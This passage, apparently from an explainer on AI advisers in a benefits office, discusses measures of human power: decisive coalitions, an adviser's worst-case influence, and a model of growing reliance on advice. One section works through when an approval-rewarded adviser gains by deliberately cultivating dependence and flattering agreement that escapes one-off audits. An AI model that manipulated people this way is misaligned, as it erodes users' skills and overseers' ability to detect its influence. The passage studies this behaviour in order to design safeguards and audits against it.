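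People may also win disagreements because somebody lets them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines a person's power as what they could still guarantee if the adviser sent the least helpful messages it could. The definition borrows from the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a person at another's mercy is unfree even if the other is kind. Suppose the vendor has tuned the office's system to withdraw any recommendation that a caseworker questions. The human win rate is then 100%, but the vendor's next update could change that. Caseworkers have little to fear from the update if they can decide claims well by themselves. Otherwise their wins depend on the vendor's goodwill, and this dependence would show up in the quarterly drill but not in the win rate.

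### Counting who could decide

Moon and Boudreaux treat power as a capacity. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Its main idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can together settle the outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. In the extreme case, which *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) states formally, a decisive coalition has only one member, who is then a dictator.

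They propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose, for example, that a caseworker, a manager and a tenants' adviser decide housing appeals by majority vote. Any two of them can settle an appeal, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two members. The office then replaces people with AI systems, one at a time.

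| Panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Only people | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people, one AI system | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One person, two AI systems | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One AI system alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coalitions in the first three rows are the same in number and size, but their membership differs greatly. In the third row, two AI systems can settle every appeal if they agree, as two copies of the same product probably will.

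The replacements combine two of the three pathways by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI reduces human agency: people leave the deciding group (disenfranchisement) and AI systems join it (AI enfranchisement). The third, agenda control, need not alter the table. Three people could keep every vote, but if software chose which two of five remedies they saw, no majority of them could choose any of the other three.

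In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, as in the bottom row of the table. This condition needs to be read together with the coalition's membership, because three people who must all agree before the panel can either grant or refuse an appeal also meet it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would allow the panel with one AI system and forbid the one with two.

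These coalition measures describe who could decide, while an audit describes whose position the institution adopted, so their results can differ widely for the same panel. Suppose the panel with two people and one AI system hears 100 appeals. The people agree on 80, and the system sides with them on 70 of those. The people split on the other 20, so the system's vote decides them. The system is on the winning side in 90 appeals, but its vote is decisive in only 20. In another office, three people might hold every vote and follow the software's advice each time. The coalition measures would show complete human control there, and only evidence about actual decisions would suggest otherwise.

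### Advice that deepens reliance

All of this evidence describes an office at a single point in time. Oberman models an adviser that can only talk, and whose advice people become more inclined to follow as they use it. In Oberman's example, a driver asks for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way without help, even though the driver's destinations never changed.

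The model tracks ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here, η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose caseworkers follow the system's advice 10% of the time when the system is introduced, each week's messages have an η of 0.02, and reliance doesn't fade. After a year, they follow it 69% of the time. If δ is also 0.02, they follow it 45% of the time after a year and level off at 50%. A display experiment in the first week would have correctly shown that the advice had little effect.

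Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded for approval would do best by deliberately building reliance. In the worked example, a reliance-building message is slightly less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. It then raises approval by up to 0.01 units in each later round, because people who rely on an adviser rate its answers more highly. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, sending such a message first brings a total gain of 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, slightly less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102. With the same adviser and reward, the best strategy therefore builds reliance in the 16-round session but never in the 15-round one. If sessions had no end and reliance never faded, the adviser would do best to send 64 such messages, stopping once people followed about 47% of its advice.

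A single audit can miss a system's growing influence even if the auditor makes no mistakes, because later conversations change the quantity the auditor certified. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. A system that warmly agreed with caseworkers for six months would produce no disagreements to count during that time, but it would have more influence when the first one came.

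Oberman examines two safeguards. A cap is a limit on influence that the interaction cannot widen, and it restricts how much people can lose from then on. Oberman's general bound on that loss is informative only when the cap is below a level set by how much the future counts. That level would be 5% in the worked example, and few offices would want advice that their staff followed so rarely. A reset wipes the accumulated reliance after a fixed number of rounds, and can remove the incentive to build it. Neither safeguard reverses the harm to a tenant who has already lost a home because of bad advice, or restores skills that caseworkers have stopped practising.

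The model is theoretical. Oberman calls it a deliberate caricature, and nobody has fitted it to data from an office. People in it either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. It leaves out the driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route, and so excludes most of what Schumaker would call persuasion. Many benefits systems also run on fixed formulas that aren't rewarded for winning people's approval. Reliance on them could still grow from habit, as Spatola found with systems that gave direct answers, so it is worth measuring repeatedly even when the adviser has no incentive.

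The benefits office could run the display experiment every six months. If the effect of advice rose from 25 points to 41 over a year, with 200 files in each half both times, the 16-point increase would have a margin of error of about 12 points. A rise to 33 points would be too small to distinguish from chance. The office should also track the caseworkers' first answers. If the share who choose "no view yet" rises from 5% to 30%, the files with that answer drop out of the experiment because they contain no disagreement, and they are probably the ones on which caseworkers rely on the system most.
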